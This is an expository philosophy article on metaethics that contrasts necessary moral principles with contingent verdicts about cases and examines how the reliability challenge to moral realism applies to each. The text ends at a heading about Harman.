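# Necessary Moral Principles and Contingent Verdicts about Cases: Where the Reliability Challenge Applies

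## What is the difference between a moral principle and a verdict about a case?

Metaethics is the study of what moral claims are about, whether any of them are true and how anyone could know them. Moral realists think that some moral claims are true, and that the most basic of these would be true whatever people believed. One of the main objections to realism is the reliability challenge, which is to explain how people come to have moral beliefs that match the moral facts if those facts are independent of us and cause nothing. Philosophers mostly raise this challenge about "our moral beliefs" in general, but these include both principles, such as that it is wrong to cause pointless suffering, and verdicts about particular events, such as that a certain invasion was wrong. Many realists hold that a true principle could not have been false, whereas a true verdict easily could have been, so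 it is not obvious that the same challenge applies to both.

### One act and two premises

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* opens with the example of a bank manager who embezzles a client's money. Almost everyone would judge that the manager acted wrongly. Defending that verdict requires a factual premise and a moral one. The factual premise is that the manager secretly moved money that the client had entrusted to the bank into a private account. The moral premise is more general, perhaps that it is wrong to take secretly for oneself what others have entrusted to one's care. The two premises together entail the verdict, but neither entails it alone.

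An auditor can settle the first premise from the bank's records, but not the second. The second premise does not mention any bank or client, and if it is true, it would still be true if this manager had never stolen anything. It may be too crude, since it makes no exception for a case where the money was the only means of saving someone's life, and a moral theorist might derive it from a deeper claim about trust or harm. But these changes only replace one moral premise with another. However far back the defence goes, it rests on some moral claim that the facts about the bank do not supply.

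In *Being Realistic About Reasons*, Scanlon (2014) extends this pattern to all normative claims, which are claims about what people ought to do or have reason to do, including moral claims. Pure normative claims "do not depend on non-normative claims at all" (quoted in Enoch and McPherson 2016, *What do you mean “This isn’t the question”?*). Pure claims and non-normative facts together make a mixed normative claim true.

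Enoch and McPherson illustrate this with a deliberately simple theory, on which one ought always to do whichever available act produces the most net pleasure. If this is the fundamental truth about what people ought to do, it is a pure claim, because no deeper normative truth combines with a fact about the world to make it true. Now suppose that telling tasteless jokes at tonight's party will not maximise pleasure. That fact and the principle together fully explain the mixed truth that one ought not to tell tasteless jokes there.

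Pure claims about reasons for action typically have the form of a conditional: if anyone is in circumstances C, they have a reason to do A. Russell's review *Being Realistic About Reasons*, which shares its title with the book it reviews, gives the example that if doing something would be painful for a person, in the relevant circumstances, that person has a reason to avoid doing it. Together with the fact that sliding a hand along a particular sharp knife would hurt, this pure claim implies that there is a reason not to do so. The pure claim could be true even if nothing were painful, as in a world with no knives and no nerves.

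Mixed claims can be quite general. "Give aspirin for headaches" doesn't mention a particular patient or date. It is decent advice for most adults, but only because aspirin relieves headaches and seldom does worse damage. If aspirin affected human bodies the way arsenic does, a doctor would have strong reason to withhold it, but it would still be true that there is reason to relieve people's pain.

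Two other ways of drawing the line recur in the debate about reliability. In *Justification and Explanation in Mathematics and Morality*, Clarke-Doane (2015) calls a moral belief *explanatorily basic* when it purports to state the conditions under which something has a moral property, such as the belief that any act of a certain kind is wrong. The belief that George W. Bush's invasion of Iraq was wrong is not explanatorily basic, because it is about one event and doesn't state what makes events wrong.

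In *Explanatory Challenges in Metaethics*, Schechter uses *fundamental moral facts* for those that, together with the non-moral facts, determine all the other moral facts. The fact that it would be better to bring vanilla ice cream to my friends' party is not fundamental if it depends partly on their detesting strawberry. Schechter gives a more serious example in *Five Kinds of Epistemic Arguments Against Robust Moral Realism*. It may be a fundamental truth that causing gratuitous harm is wrong, but whether a particular remark would cause such harm, and so be wrong, depends on what its words mean in a particular community.

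These definitions are all about what explains what, and none of them mentions necessity. Most parties to the debate accept the further thesis that pure claims could not have been false, but a few deny it. A moral claim can also be necessary without being basic. If the simple pleasure theory were necessarily true, it would also be necessarily true that one ought not to tell a joke when telling it fails to maximise pleasure, but this truth about jokes would explain nothing that the theory does not already explain.

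A *pure moral principle* is a moral claim whose truth does not depend on contingent non-moral facts. It typically has the form "any act with features N is wrong", and it may be basic or derived. A *case verdict* is a moral claim about an actual act, person or event, and its truth depends partly on contingent non-moral facts.

### Possible worlds and supervenience

"Necessary" and "contingent" concern how things could have been, and philosophers usually explain them using possible worlds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a possible world as a possibility that leaves nothing open. The possibility that someone is walking a dog right now is not a possible world, because it leaves open whether the walker has a jacket on, how many stars the galaxy contains, and whether the Turks captured Constantinople in 1453. The actual world is the possible world that obtains. A claim is necessary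 if it is true in every possible world, and contingent if it is true in some and false in others.

Some standards of possibility are stricter than others. "All bachelors are unmarried" is necessary because of what the words mean. "Atoms of gold contain 79 protons" had to be discovered, since nobody could have learned it by reflecting on the word "gold". But a substance made of other atoms would not have been gold, so philosophers commonly call the claim *metaphysically* necessary, or true in every way things could really have been. Realists who call moral principles necessary usually mean this kind of necessity, although Kit Fine and Gideon Rosen have proposed a weaker kind for them.

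Possible worlds also help us evaluate counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened if something had been different, such as "If the client had agreed to the transfer, the manager would have done nothing wrong." On the standard account, due to David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker, this claim is true if the manager does nothing wrong in the worlds most like ours where the client agrees. Those worlds differ from ours in the agreement and its consequences, but banks and money are the same.

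It seems that no second act could be right if it were exactly like the embezzlement in how much the manager took and how, what the clients trusted the manager to do, what the money was spent on, and every consequence for everyone. The general thesis, called *supervenience*, is that there can be no moral difference without some non-moral difference.

The thesis has a weak and a strong form. The strong form is that, necessarily, if anything has a moral property F, it has some non-moral property G such that, necessarily, everything with G has F. The weak form drops the second "necessarily", so it requires consistency only within each world. Weak supervenience would allow both a "utilitarian" world, where the right acts are always those that maximise happiness, and a "Kantian" world, where they are always those that obey Kant's categorical imperative (roughly, act only on policies that everyone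 could follow). Strong supervenience rules out that pairing. If the embezzlement was wrong, and G is its complete non-moral description, then every act that fits G, in any possible world, is wrong too.

The term "non-moral" needs careful definition. If goodness is identical with pleasantness, then a difference in how pleasant two situations are is already a moral difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia treats this as a reason for caution about the thesis as usually worded. It matters less for the debate about reliability, because the realists who face the strongest form of the challenge deny that goodness is identical with pleasantness or any other natural property.

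Supervenience describes a pattern without explaining it. Scanlon's explanation is that mixed truths vary with the non-normative facts because pure truths, which do not vary, connect the two. Enoch and McPherson reply that the same puzzle arises for pure truths. A pure claim that ties obligation to maximising pleasure is itself a necessary connection between a normative property and a non-normative one, which is the kind of connection that seemed to need explaining. They are right that something remains to be explained. But their objection does not challenge the claim that mixed truths depend on both fixed principles and varying facts, and the question about reliability needs only that claim.

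### Why "general" does not mean "necessary"

Whether a moral claim is general or particular does not determine whether it is necessary or contingent. The aspirin rule is general but contingent, and supervenience implies that a verdict about a particular case is necessary when the case's non-moral facts are fully specified.

| | Necessary if true | Contingent |
|---|---|---|
| **General** | A pure principle: "Causing gratuitous harm is wrong." | A rule that holds only given certain facts: "Give aspirin for headaches." |
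| **Particular** | A verdict on a fully described case: "In the story, where the manager does exactly this to exactly this client, the manager acts wrongly." | A verdict on an actual case: "That manager acted wrongly." |

The lower left cell is the surprising one. Suppose a story about an embezzling manager stipulates everything morally relevant: the sums, the client's state of mind, the lack of any emergency, and the consequences. A reader judges that the manager acts wrongly. No discovery about a real bank could overturn this judgement, because the story fixes the facts. Given strong supervenience, the judgement is true in every possible world if it is true in any, since it amounts to the claim that an act with just those features would be wrong.

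The verdict on the real manager could also be false because the records are misleading and the client had in fact agreed. Even if the records are accurate, the client could have agreed, and then the verdict would have been false. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, makes the same point about Hitler. Realists believe that Hitler was morally depraved, whatever anyone thinks about it. But they also accept that this truth is contingent, since he would not have been depraved if he had valued peace and universal human rights instead of dictatorial power and genocide.

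Most thought experiments in moral philosophy belong in the lower left cell. A philosopher who tests a principle against an imagined case is testing one claim that is necessary if true against another, and contingent facts about the world play no part. The two claims still differ, because only the principle picks out the features that matter. A complete description of a case includes details such as the colour of the office carpet, and a correct verdict on the case does not tell anyone that the carpet is irrelevant.

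The upper right cell contains much of everyday morality, including rules about medicines, speed limits, and what to say at funerals. People can get these rules wrong through ignorance of pharmacology or local custom, without any moral failing or moral mistake. They need both the non-moral facts and something moral to get them right. The same is true of verdicts on actual cases, so a person's record in the right-hand column combines moral and non-moral success.

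### What the realist has to explain

The usual target of the reliability challenge is *robust moral realism*, which Schechter spells out in seven theses: (1) moral sentences purport to state facts; (2) some things have basic moral properties; (3) the fundamental moral facts do not depend on our minds, language or social practices; (4) moral properties are not natural properties, and nothing natural fully accounts for them; (5) people could have been largely wrong about morality; (6) they are not in fact largely wrong, at least after reflection and discussion; and (7) many of their moral beliefs are justified. Schechter takes the fourth thesis to imply that moral facts do not cause natural events, including events in anyone's brain.

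The independence thesis covers only the fundamental facts. Any sensible realist accepts that which ice cream to bring depends on people's tastes, and that which remarks are cruel depends on their language. The thesis about error excludes a view on which every coherent moral practice has its own set of properties to match. On that view, members of a society who say "causing gratuitous suffering is wrong, but not on Tuesdays" would be speaking truly, in their sense of "wrong". There would be little left to explain, because everyone would be bound to be right.

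The challenge came to ethics from the philosophy of mathematics. In 1973 Paul Benacerraf asked how anyone could know about numbers if numbers are abstract and cause nothing. He relied on a theory, popular at the time, that knowing a fact requires a causal link to it. That theory has since lost most of its support, because people can know that there will be a newspaper tomorrow even though tomorrow's newspaper has caused nothing yet. Hartry Field restated the challenge without the theory, asking how mathematicians' beliefs come to be reliable, whatever knowledge may require. Lutz, in *The Reliability Challenge in Moral Epistemology*, quotes the comparison that made Field's version famous. Someone claims that nearly all their beliefs about a remote village in Nepal are true, although no mechanism connects those beliefs with what happens there. Field thought one would accept this only as a last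 resort.

Street reached a similar worry through evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who cared about their own survival and their children, and would have done so whether or not such caring matched an independent truth about value. If a realist says that selection and moral truth are unrelated, then selection could have led us to moral truth only by coincidence. If the realist says instead that selection favoured people *because* they grasped moral truths, that is a scientific hypothesis, and Street considers it a poor one. Caring for children led people to look after them, which is enough to explain why the attitude spread.

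Enoch (2010), who defends realism, tries to state the strongest version of the challenge in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*. The challenge is to explain a correlation. In the version Lutz quotes from Enoch's 2011 book, when people accept a normative judgement it is very often true, and when they reject one it is very often false. The realist cannot say that our judgements make the normative truths true, because those truths are independent of us, or that the truths cause our judgements, because they cause nothing. Something else might account for both, as a low-pressure system accounts for both a falling barometer and rain. If no such factor is found, the realist cannot explain this striking correlation.

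Schechter regards this as the best reading of Street's argument and concludes that the argument does not really need evolution. Evolutionary theory makes the gap easier to see but did not create it. The challenge relies on an ordinary principle of theory choice, that it counts against a theory if something striking within its scope turns out to be an accident, though other considerations can outweigh this. Lutz goes further and doubts that the challenge, so understood, has anything special to do with knowledge. It has the same structure as the complaint that realists cannot explain supervenience, except that there the unexplained match is between moral facts and natural facts rather than between moral facts and beliefs.

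Enoch's own answer appeals to a third factor. He suggests that survival has positive moral value, and that because evolution "aims at" survival, it gave people motives, and eventually moral beliefs, that tend to favour things that are in fact good. An obvious objection is that this assumes a moral truth in order to explain why people are good at recognising moral truths. Schechter replies that the realist is being asked for an explanation, not a justification, and so may use moral claims to give one. Clarke-Doane makes a parallel point about perception, that any account of why eyesight is reliable takes for granted that there are rocks and predators to see. That seems fair as a general rule, but a principle about the value of survival more easily explains why people judge particular rescues and killings correctly than why they are right about the value of survival itself.

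### Sensitivity and safety

In Schechter's list of theses, "reliable" means only that people's actual moral beliefs are true considerably more often than chance would predict. Many philosophers think the interesting question is what people would have believed in other circumstances, which this definition does not cover. They use two notions to address that question.

A belief is *sensitive* if the believer would not have held it had it been false. Clarke-Doane discusses a case from Richard Joyce in which people discover that they believe Napoleon lost at Waterloo only because they once took a pill that produces this belief. The belief is true, but if Napoleon had won, the pill would still have made them believe that he lost. So the belief is insensitive, which is why the discovery is unsettling.

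A belief is *safe* if the believer could not easily have formed a false belief on the matter. For example, people's belief that 1 + 1 = 2 is safe because they could not easily have come to believe that 1 + 1 = 3. The definition includes "on the matter" because even a necessarily true belief can be unsafe. If someone tosses a coin to decide whether 223 is prime, and so comes to believe that it is, that belief could not have been false, because 223 is prime in every possible world. But it is unsafe, because the same person would have held a false belief about the same question if the coin had landed the other way.

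Sensitivity and safety matter because Clarke-Doane holds that new information can undermine a set of beliefs only by giving a reason to doubt that they are sensitive or safe. Schechter objects that this makes beliefs in necessary truths too easy to defend. Whoever is right, the two tests apply differently to principles and verdicts. "If the invasion of Iraq had not been wrong" describes a real possibility, such as a war fought for other reasons and with other results, but "if gratuitous harm had not been wrong" describes no possible world, provided the principle is necessary.

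The classic statements of the challenge leave it unclear whether the realist must explain why our beliefs in moral principles tend to be true, why our verdicts about cases do, or both. Field's example of a Nepalese village involves contingent events, like the facts behind a verdict about a case, but Field was writing about mathematics, where the truths could not have been otherwise. The widespread judgements that Street lists as products of natural selection are all general, such as the judgement that people have greater obligations to their own children than to strangers. The correlation Enoch describes covers every normative judgement, including "that manager acted wrongly", but in the same passage he claims causal inertness only for "at least basic" normative truths.

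## Are pure moral principles necessary truths?

Most realists assume that a true moral principle could not have been false. Their usual reason is supervenience, the thesis that no two acts could differ morally without differing in some other way. If that thesis is correct, every true verdict must be backed by a moral claim that holds in every possible world. Some philosophers reply that moral principles have only a weaker kind of necessity, and others doubt that verdicts depend on principles at all.

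### The argument from supervenience

Swinburne gives a short version of the argument in *What difference does God make to morality?* (2008) and develops it in a longer 2015 article. The argument applies to the embezzling bank manager as follows.

1. The manager's act was wrong, but it might not have been. The client might have agreed to the transfer.
2. An act's moral status could have been different only if something non-moral had been different too. The difference need not lie in the act itself. It might lie in how a society is organised, or in how common crime is there.
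3. Take every non-moral property of the manager's act, including its relations to everything around it, and call the whole collection N. No act in any possible world has N without being wrong.
4. So "any act with N is wrong" is a necessary truth.
5. It is a contingent and non-moral truth that the manager's act has N.
6. Together, (4) and (5) entail the verdict.

In symbols, with W for "is wrong" and □ for "necessarily", the contingent moral truth Wa follows from the contingent non-moral truth Na and the necessary moral truth □∀x(Nx → Wx). The same reasoning applies to any example, so every true contingent moral claim follows from a necessary moral claim and a contingent non-moral one. Swinburne concludes that if there are any moral truths, some are necessary, though these may be very complicated. For instance, a principle about promises might condemn breaking them only in a long list of circumstances.

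The principle in step 4 can be no more necessary than the supervenience thesis in step 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several strengths the thesis might have. It might hold only across worlds that share our laws of nature, across all metaphysically possible worlds, or across everything conceptually possible. In the first case, the argument would show only that "any act with N is wrong" is true in worlds with our laws of nature.

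Swinburne chooses the strongest option. He holds that the concept of the moral makes it senseless to suppose that an act is wrong in one world and good in another world exactly like it. But even if that is right, it doesn't follow that any particular principle is true in virtue of moral concepts. A utilitarian and a Kantian can agree that exact duplicates must have the same moral status, yet each can think the other's principle is false without misunderstanding the word "wrong". They both believe that whichever principle is true is true in every world. Simon Blackburn has long used this gap to challenge realists, asking why there could not be a mixture of utilitarian and Kantian worlds if each kind is conceivable by itself.

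In the later article, Swinburne tries to close the gap with reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting general principles and judgements about clear examples until they fit together. Swinburne argues that this method uncovers logically necessary truths such as "if it is scarlet, it is red", and can uncover moral ones in the same way. The argument relies on the hypothesis that most people have acquired the same concept of moral goodness from different examples, which Swinburne admits is contingent. Realists who claim only that principles are metaphysically necessary, as most do, don't need that hypothesis.

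The whole argument still depends on step 2, and the main evidence for that step is particular cases. In *the price of supervenience*, Schroeder (2013) gives the example that the fact that Carol Schroeder is Mark Schroeder's mother is not a reason for him to torture her. It seems absurd that this claim could have been false while every non-moral fact stayed the same. The blog post *Moral Supervenience* (2013) makes the same point with a world otherwise just like ours in which Hitler was virtuous. The post responds to Gerald Harrison, who had argued that supervenience is not a conceptual truth.

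Not everyone thinks that such cases establish the general thesis. Roberts (2023), in *The Truth in the Truth in Particularism*, defends Joseph Raz's argument against it and remarks that there are few arguments in its favour. Roberts thinks the best of these is that the general thesis would explain the many specific theses people find compelling. Even if Raz is right, this only weakens Swinburne's argument to a limited extent. The step from the verdict on the manager to a necessary truth needs only the claim that *this* act could not have been permissible with all its non-moral properties unchanged. Someone who accepts this claim, and accepts that the same is true of any other act with those properties, has accepted one necessary moral truth.

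### Price's stronger view

Swinburne allows that some moral truths are contingent, but the eighteenth-century philosopher Richard Price seems to have held that none are. Price compared morality with geometry: "Whatever a triangle is, that it is unchangeably and eternally." In the same way, he thought, a wrong action is wrong by its nature, and no human or divine power could make it otherwise.

Everyday moral verdicts seem plainly contingent. Schroeder had promised to attend a meeting of the Princeton Ethicists Network, so it would have been wrong not to show up. If Schroeder had not made that promise, staying at home would not have been wrong.

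Schroeder suggests, on Price's behalf, looking at claims that mix mathematics with something else. For example, two planets are closer to the Sun than Earth is, two have orbits between those of Venus and Jupiter, and together they equal the number of gas giants. This is contingent, since the solar system could have formed differently, but it depends on the necessary truth that 2 + 2 = 4, and nobody concludes that arithmetic is contingent. Schroeder calls such claims "bastard" mathematical claims, as opposed to pure ones. He proposes that Price treat the verdict about the meeting in the same way, as depending on both the contingent fact that staying at home breaks a promise and the necessary truth that breaking promises is wrong.

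Price and Swinburne can therefore agree about which verdicts are true in which possible worlds, but they disagree about whether a contingent verdict is a moral truth in the strict sense. Schroeder points out a difficulty with Price's answer. Few people would have called the claim about the planets mathematics, but "it would be wrong to miss the meeting" is as clear an example of a moral claim as there is. Price's defenders must find a class of pure claims so central to morality that ordinary verdicts count as moral only because they are connected to those claims.

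Scanlon, for example, takes the basic normative claims to have the form R(p, x, c, a), meaning that fact p is a reason for person x in circumstances c to do a. Reasons are a good candidate for the centre of ethics, but ordinary claims about them are often contingent. That a paper is insightful, for instance, is a reason to keep reading it only if it is in fact insightful. So Scanlon says that a pure claim of this form means that p *would* be a reason if it were true, and that the claim holds whether or not p is true. Schroeder objects that this explains the supposedly basic claim in terms of the ordinary, contingent notion of a reason, but allows that Scanlon may have meant it only as a guide to what R is. The objection does not affect Swinburne's argument, because Swinburne argues only that some moral truths are necessary and does not try to identify the most basic ones.

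### Why necessity needs explaining

Robust realists find it hard to say why moral principles are necessary. A red square has to be red because being red is part of being a red square. Water has to be H2O because being water just is being composed of H2O. Someone who thinks that wrongness is wholly distinct from every natural property can't explain the necessity of moral principles in either of these ways.

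Many philosophers accept Hume's Dictum, the principle that there are no necessary connections between distinct things. Price's view gives realists a partial answer to the objection that their position violates it. If pure moral truths never vary, they don't vary with the natural facts, just as the truths of arithmetic don't vary with those of biology. Bastard moral claims do vary with natural facts, but only because they are partly about those facts.

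Schroeder, who rejects robust realism, thinks this is real progress but sees two limits. First, it does not explain why the pure truths are necessary. Second, Scanlon's R, which relates a fact, a person, circumstances and an action, would violate a stricter reading of Hume's Dictum, on which no relation at all holds necessarily between distinct things. Gordon's *Resurrecting the Hume's Dictum argument against metaethical non-naturalism* (2023) defends the objection by formulating more modest and precise versions of the dictum.

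*Supervenience and the Autonomy of Essence* (2024) describes a difficulty for realists, who seem forced either to give up the deep discontinuity between normative facts and all others or to accept mysterious connections between them. Stephanie Leary suggests that the connections can be explained by properties whose natures link the two kinds of fact. It might be part of what pain is that certain bodily states are sufficient for it, and also that painful experiences are bad. Painful experiences would then have to be bad, though badness itself would have no natural definition. One worry is that if the nature of pain guarantees badness, then pain seems to constitute badness, which robust realists wanted to deny.

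### Fine and Rosen on normative necessity

Kit Fine suggested avoiding the problem by denying that principles are metaphysically necessary. On Fine's account, a claim is metaphysically necessary when it is true because of the natures of things. For example, it is the nature of gold to have 79 protons in each atom. Fine proposed that moral principles have their own weaker kind of necessity, as the laws of nature might. Gideon Rosen turned this suggestion into an argument in *What is normative necessity?* (2020). A simplified version of the argument goes like this.

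1. If robust realism is true, nobody can define wrongness in wholly non-normative terms.
2. Whatever is metaphysically necessary is so because of the nature of something.
3. Suppose that supervenience holds with metaphysical necessity. Then, necessarily, an act is wrong if and only if it meets one of the conditions on some list, N₁ or N₂ or N₃ and so on, all of them non-normative. The list may be infinite.
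4. If this is due to the nature of wrongness, the list defines wrongness, which contradicts (1).
5. If it is due to the natures of the non-normative properties, then morality is built into what those properties are. But nothing about what it is to be a proton, for example, involves goodness.
6. So supervenience does not hold with metaphysical necessity.

Leary replies to steps 4 and 5 by appealing to properties that are neither purely normative nor purely non-normative. Another reply is to reject step 2. Fine's theory of necessity is influential but disputed, and Rosen (2025), in *The Modal Status of Generative Principles*, still asks what kind of claim can belong to the nature of a property. He wants to explain why the principles by which complex things arise from simple ones are necessary, without also admitting bogus principles that would prove the existence of gods. It would be rash to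 give up the metaphysical necessity of moral principles because of Fine's theory while that question is open. But a realist who accepts the theory has to answer Rosen's argument.

Rosen's positive proposal is easier to accept. A claim is *normatively necessary* if it would have been true no matter how the non-normative facts had been. "Causing gratuitous harm is wrong" meets this condition if it would still have been true had people lived underwater, felt pain only in their left hands, or all approved of cruelty, and under any other change in the non-normative facts. "That manager acted wrongly" is not normatively necessary, because it would have been false if the client had agreed.

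On this view, some metaphysically possible worlds match ours in every non-moral respect, but the manager did nothing wrong in them because different moral principles hold there. That sounds as bad as the world with a virtuous Hitler, though the view can keep much of what made supervenience attractive. For example, it seems that anyone exactly like Martin Luther King in every natural respect would also have been a good person. The view can accept this counterfactual because the possible worlds most like ours share our moral principles, so King's duplicate is good in all of them.

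Rosen (2017), in *Scanlon's modal metaphysics*, recommends the same view to Scanlon, who says that pure principles are necessary and suggests that the necessity is metaphysical. Rosen argues that Scanlon's other commitments fit better with some pure principles being metaphysically contingent, and necessary only in a weaker sense. Scanlon (2017), in *Normative realism and ontology*, answers Rosen and other critics by clarifying how to interpret supervenience. Scanlon's explanation of why mixed truths vary requires pure principles to stay the same however the non-normative facts vary. It doesn't seem to require them to be true in every metaphysically possible world, so Scanlon could probably accept Rosen's amendment and keep the explanation.

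Marc Lange, a critic of the notion of normative necessity, argues that it is not weaker than metaphysical necessity. When a weaker necessity conflicts with a stronger one, the weaker should give way. For instance, if we suppose that something travels faster than light, we give up a law of physics and keep arithmetic. If normative necessity were weaker, moral principles should likewise give way whenever a supposition forces a choice between them and metaphysical necessities, but Lange gives examples in which they do not.

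Contingency also raises a problem about coincidence. Realists commonly hold that persons have a special value. If that principle is metaphysically contingent, persons could have existed without having that value. The existence of persons is also contingent. So it looks lucky that the kind of being with special value actually exists. A realist who thinks that persons could not have lacked this value has less to explain, since only their existence is contingent. The apparent coincidence is awkward for a realist who wanted normative necessity to reduce the number of unexplained connections.

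### Hattiangadi's conceivability argument

Anandi Hattiangadi also concludes that basic principles are metaphysically contingent, but she models her argument on David Chalmers's argument that the physical facts do not settle the facts about consciousness. She starts with a complete list of the natural facts about our world, including a final clause saying that nothing exists beyond what the list requires. If utilitarianism is true and someone ought to kill one person to save five, a critic of utilitarianism could accept the whole list and still say that the killing is forbidden. The critic would be mistaken, but would not contradict anything on the list or misuse the word "forbidden". So the list combined with the critic's verdict seems coherent. Hattiangadi argues that if the combination remains coherent on ideal reflection, it describes a real possibility, and supervenience is false.

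Some people can't imagine that Hitler did all the same things and did no wrong, but moral disgust may be stopping them. Hattiangadi's argument also doesn't depend on that case. Supervenience fails if even one pair of naturally identical worlds differs morally, and it is easier to imagine two worlds that differ only in whether it is right to kill one person to save five.

The most familiar reply to such arguments is that a situation can be coherently described and still be impossible. People could once coherently suppose that water was not H2O, but water could not have been anything else. Hattiangadi responds that this model does not suit robust realists, because they deny that "good" refers to a natural property in the way that "water" refers to whatever the stuff in rivers turns out to be.

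Mathematics is a better model for pure moral principles. In 1644 Marin Mersenne listed 2⁶⁷ − 1 as a prime number, and in 1876 Édouard Lucas proved that it is not. Mersenne understood the word "prime", but there is no possible world in which that number is prime. Hattiangadi would answer that *ideal* reflection would have revealed Mersenne's mistake, whereas no amount of reflection leads from the natural facts to the moral ones. To support this, Hattiangadi examines several ways reflection might do so, including through definitions of moral terms and claims about the natures of things, and argues that robust realists cannot use any of them.

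This part of the argument is less convincing than the rest. Many realists hold that people can know basic moral principles by reflection even though the principles are not true by definition. If they are right, an ideal thinker would reject the false principle, and the critic's description would not be ideally coherent. Hattiangadi's survey shows that such knowledge is hard to explain, which realists already knew. It doesn't show that the knowledge is impossible, and Hattiangadi allows that the survey may leave out some options.

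### Do principles explain verdicts?

Swinburne infers necessary principles from supervenience. In *The Metaphysics of Moral Explanations*, Fogal and Risberg use principles to explain supervenience. Holding both views is not circular, just as a doctor can infer an infection from a fever that the infection explains.

On Fogal and Risberg's account, the full explanation of a particular moral fact has two parts: a natural fact about the act and a moral principle. To use their deliberately crude example, a lie was wrong because it was a lie and because lying is wrong. The principle is part of what makes the act wrong, much as a law of nature helps to explain an effect without being one of its causes. Two acts with all the same natural properties share the first part of the explanation, and they also share the second if the principles are the same in every possible world. They then cannot differ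 in whether they are wrong, as supervenience requires.

Fogal and Risberg assume that fundamental moral principles are metaphysically necessary if they are true at all, which they call a substantive but plausible assumption. They also treat rejecting strong supervenience as a disadvantage for any theory. But the explanation has the same structure if the necessity is weaker. If the principles are the same only across normatively possible worlds, then supervenience holds only across those worlds. Fogal and Risberg point out that Rosen therefore has to explain why the principles are fixed within this smaller range.

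Critics sometimes say that explaining supervenience by necessary principles merely restates the problem. Fogal and Risberg reply that supervenience is a claim only about which properties go together, not about what explains what. Their reply is fair, and their account does explain why the properties go together. But it leaves open why the principles are necessary, which is the question Schroeder and Rosen press.

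Selim Berker thinks that moral explanation starts with particular facts. On his view, the fact that an act maximised happiness might fully explain why it was required, without help from any principle. The utilitarian principle would then be a summary: necessarily, an act is required if and only if, and fully because, it maximises happiness. This resembles David Hume's view that laws of nature summarise what happens rather than make it happen.

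Fogal and Risberg object that Berker cannot explain supervenience. Suppose that a person called Matti is good, and that some of his natural properties fully explain this. A full explanation guarantees what it explains, so Matti would be good in any world where he had those properties. Folke has exactly the same properties, but Berker's explanation only connects particular facts about Matti, so it doesn't guarantee that Folke is good. A general principle covering them both would guarantee this, but on Berker's view the principle is true partly because Matti and Folke are each good for the same reason, so it cannot also explain why they are good.

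Berker can point out that the summary begins with "necessarily", so it does entail that Folke is good. That seems correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, since Fogal and Risberg want to know why a summary of separate facts should have no exceptions in any possible world. *Moral Principles are Not Moral Laws* raises a related doubt about treating principles as generalisations of any kind. It argues that generalisations cannot by themselves explain moral phenomena or ground the necessary connections between reasons and obligations. Still, Berker's view concerns the direction of explanation, so someone who accepts it can agree with Swinburne about which moral claims are true in every possible world.

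### Dancy and principles too long to state

Jonathan Dancy's *particularism* breaks more radically with principles. Dancy argues that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count against it in another. The fact that an outing would be fun is usually a reason to go, but if the outing is to watch a public execution, the spectators' fun seems to make it worse. Dancy finds the same pattern in reasons for belief. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But for someone who knows they have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue.

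If reasons behave like this, a principle such as "the fact that an act would be fun always counts in its favour" is false. Other principles could still be true. A defender of principles can add the exceptions, saying that fun counts in favour of an act unless it is fun at someone else's suffering. Dancy replies that we have no reason to expect the list of exceptions to end, and that competent moral judges do not need such a list. Examples alone can't settle this disagreement, because each new exception can be taken either to refute a principle or to improve it.

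Particularism need not conflict with supervenience, though Fogal and Risberg note that some extreme versions do. A complete description of a case leaves no room for a further fact to reverse the verdict, because every non-moral fact is already in it. Schroeder gives a construction that makes this precise. Let F₁, F₂, F₃ and so on be the complete non-moral descriptions of every possible wrong act. Given strong supervenience, □∀x(F₁x → Wx) is true, and so is the corresponding conditional for each of the other descriptions. Let B be all these conditionals joined by "and", and let A be all the descriptions joined by "or". Then, necessarily,

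x is wrong if and only if (x satisfies A, and B is true).

If x satisfies A, it fits one of the descriptions, so by B it is wrong. Conversely, if x is wrong, it satisfies A because A includes x's own complete description, and B is true because it is true in every world. So every claim that an act is wrong is equivalent to a contingent non-moral claim combined with a necessary moral one, even if Dancy is right that no useful principle is true.

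The descriptions must use only repeatable properties, which more than one thing could have. If "being this very manager's act" could be part of F₁, the conditional might apply to only one possible act and imply nothing about others. Even with that restriction, most people would not call B a principle, because it is infinitely long and full of irrelevant detail. Schroeder doubts that it is a *pure* moral claim, since each of its conditionals starts from a complete list of non-moral facts, and nothing purely moral appears to connect them.

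Supervenience does not guarantee that there are usable moral principles. Suppose that only thirty features could matter morally, and that each is either present or absent. There would then be 2³⁰ complete descriptions, a little over a billion, each with a verdict. If an act were wrong exactly when it was both deceptive and harmful, one short sentence would settle every case. But *any* assignment of verdicts to descriptions satisfies supervenience, as long as the same assignment holds in every world. Nearly all the possible assignments are so irregular that stating one would take almost as long as listing every verdict. The case for short moral principles must therefore rest on something other than supervenience, such as the impression that only a few features of the embezzlement made it wrong.

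### What happens to the split between principles and verdicts

The positions differ in what they say about the two sides of the contrast.

| Position | Principles | Verdicts on actual cases |
|---|---|---|
| Swinburne | True in every possible world | Contingent moral truths, each backed by a necessary one |
| Price, as Schroeder reconstructs him | True in every possible world | Contingent, but not moral truths in the strict sense |
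| Fogal and Risberg | Metaphysically necessary, and part of what makes verdicts true | Contingent, and explained by principles and natural facts together |
| Fine and Rosen; Hattiangadi | Metaphysically contingent, but normatively necessary | Contingent in both senses |
| Berker | Necessary summaries, which explain nothing | Contingent, and fully explained by particular natural facts |
| Dancy | Perhaps none that anyone could state | Contingent; complete descriptions still necessitate verdicts if supervenience holds |

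All of them can accept that if the client had agreed to the transfer, the verdict on the bank manager would have been false but the true pure principles would have been the same. The contrast that the reliability challenge needs can therefore hold even if moral principles are not true in every possible world, because it requires only that principles stay fixed while ordinary facts vary.

The dissenters change what it means to suppose that a principle is false. On Rosen's view, "if causing gratuitous harm had not been wrong" may describe a metaphysically possible world, but no change in the non-normative facts would have brought it about.

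## Why would beliefs about cases change when the moral facts change?

If the client had agreed to the transfer, the bank manager would have done nothing wrong, and an auditor who found a letter of consent would not have condemned the transfer. The auditor's verdict seems to change with the moral facts, although robust realists hold that moral facts cause nothing. Philosophers disagree about how far this pattern extends and what it shows. The debate began with Gilbert Harman, who argued that moral facts do not help explain people's moral judgements.

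### Harman's burning cat

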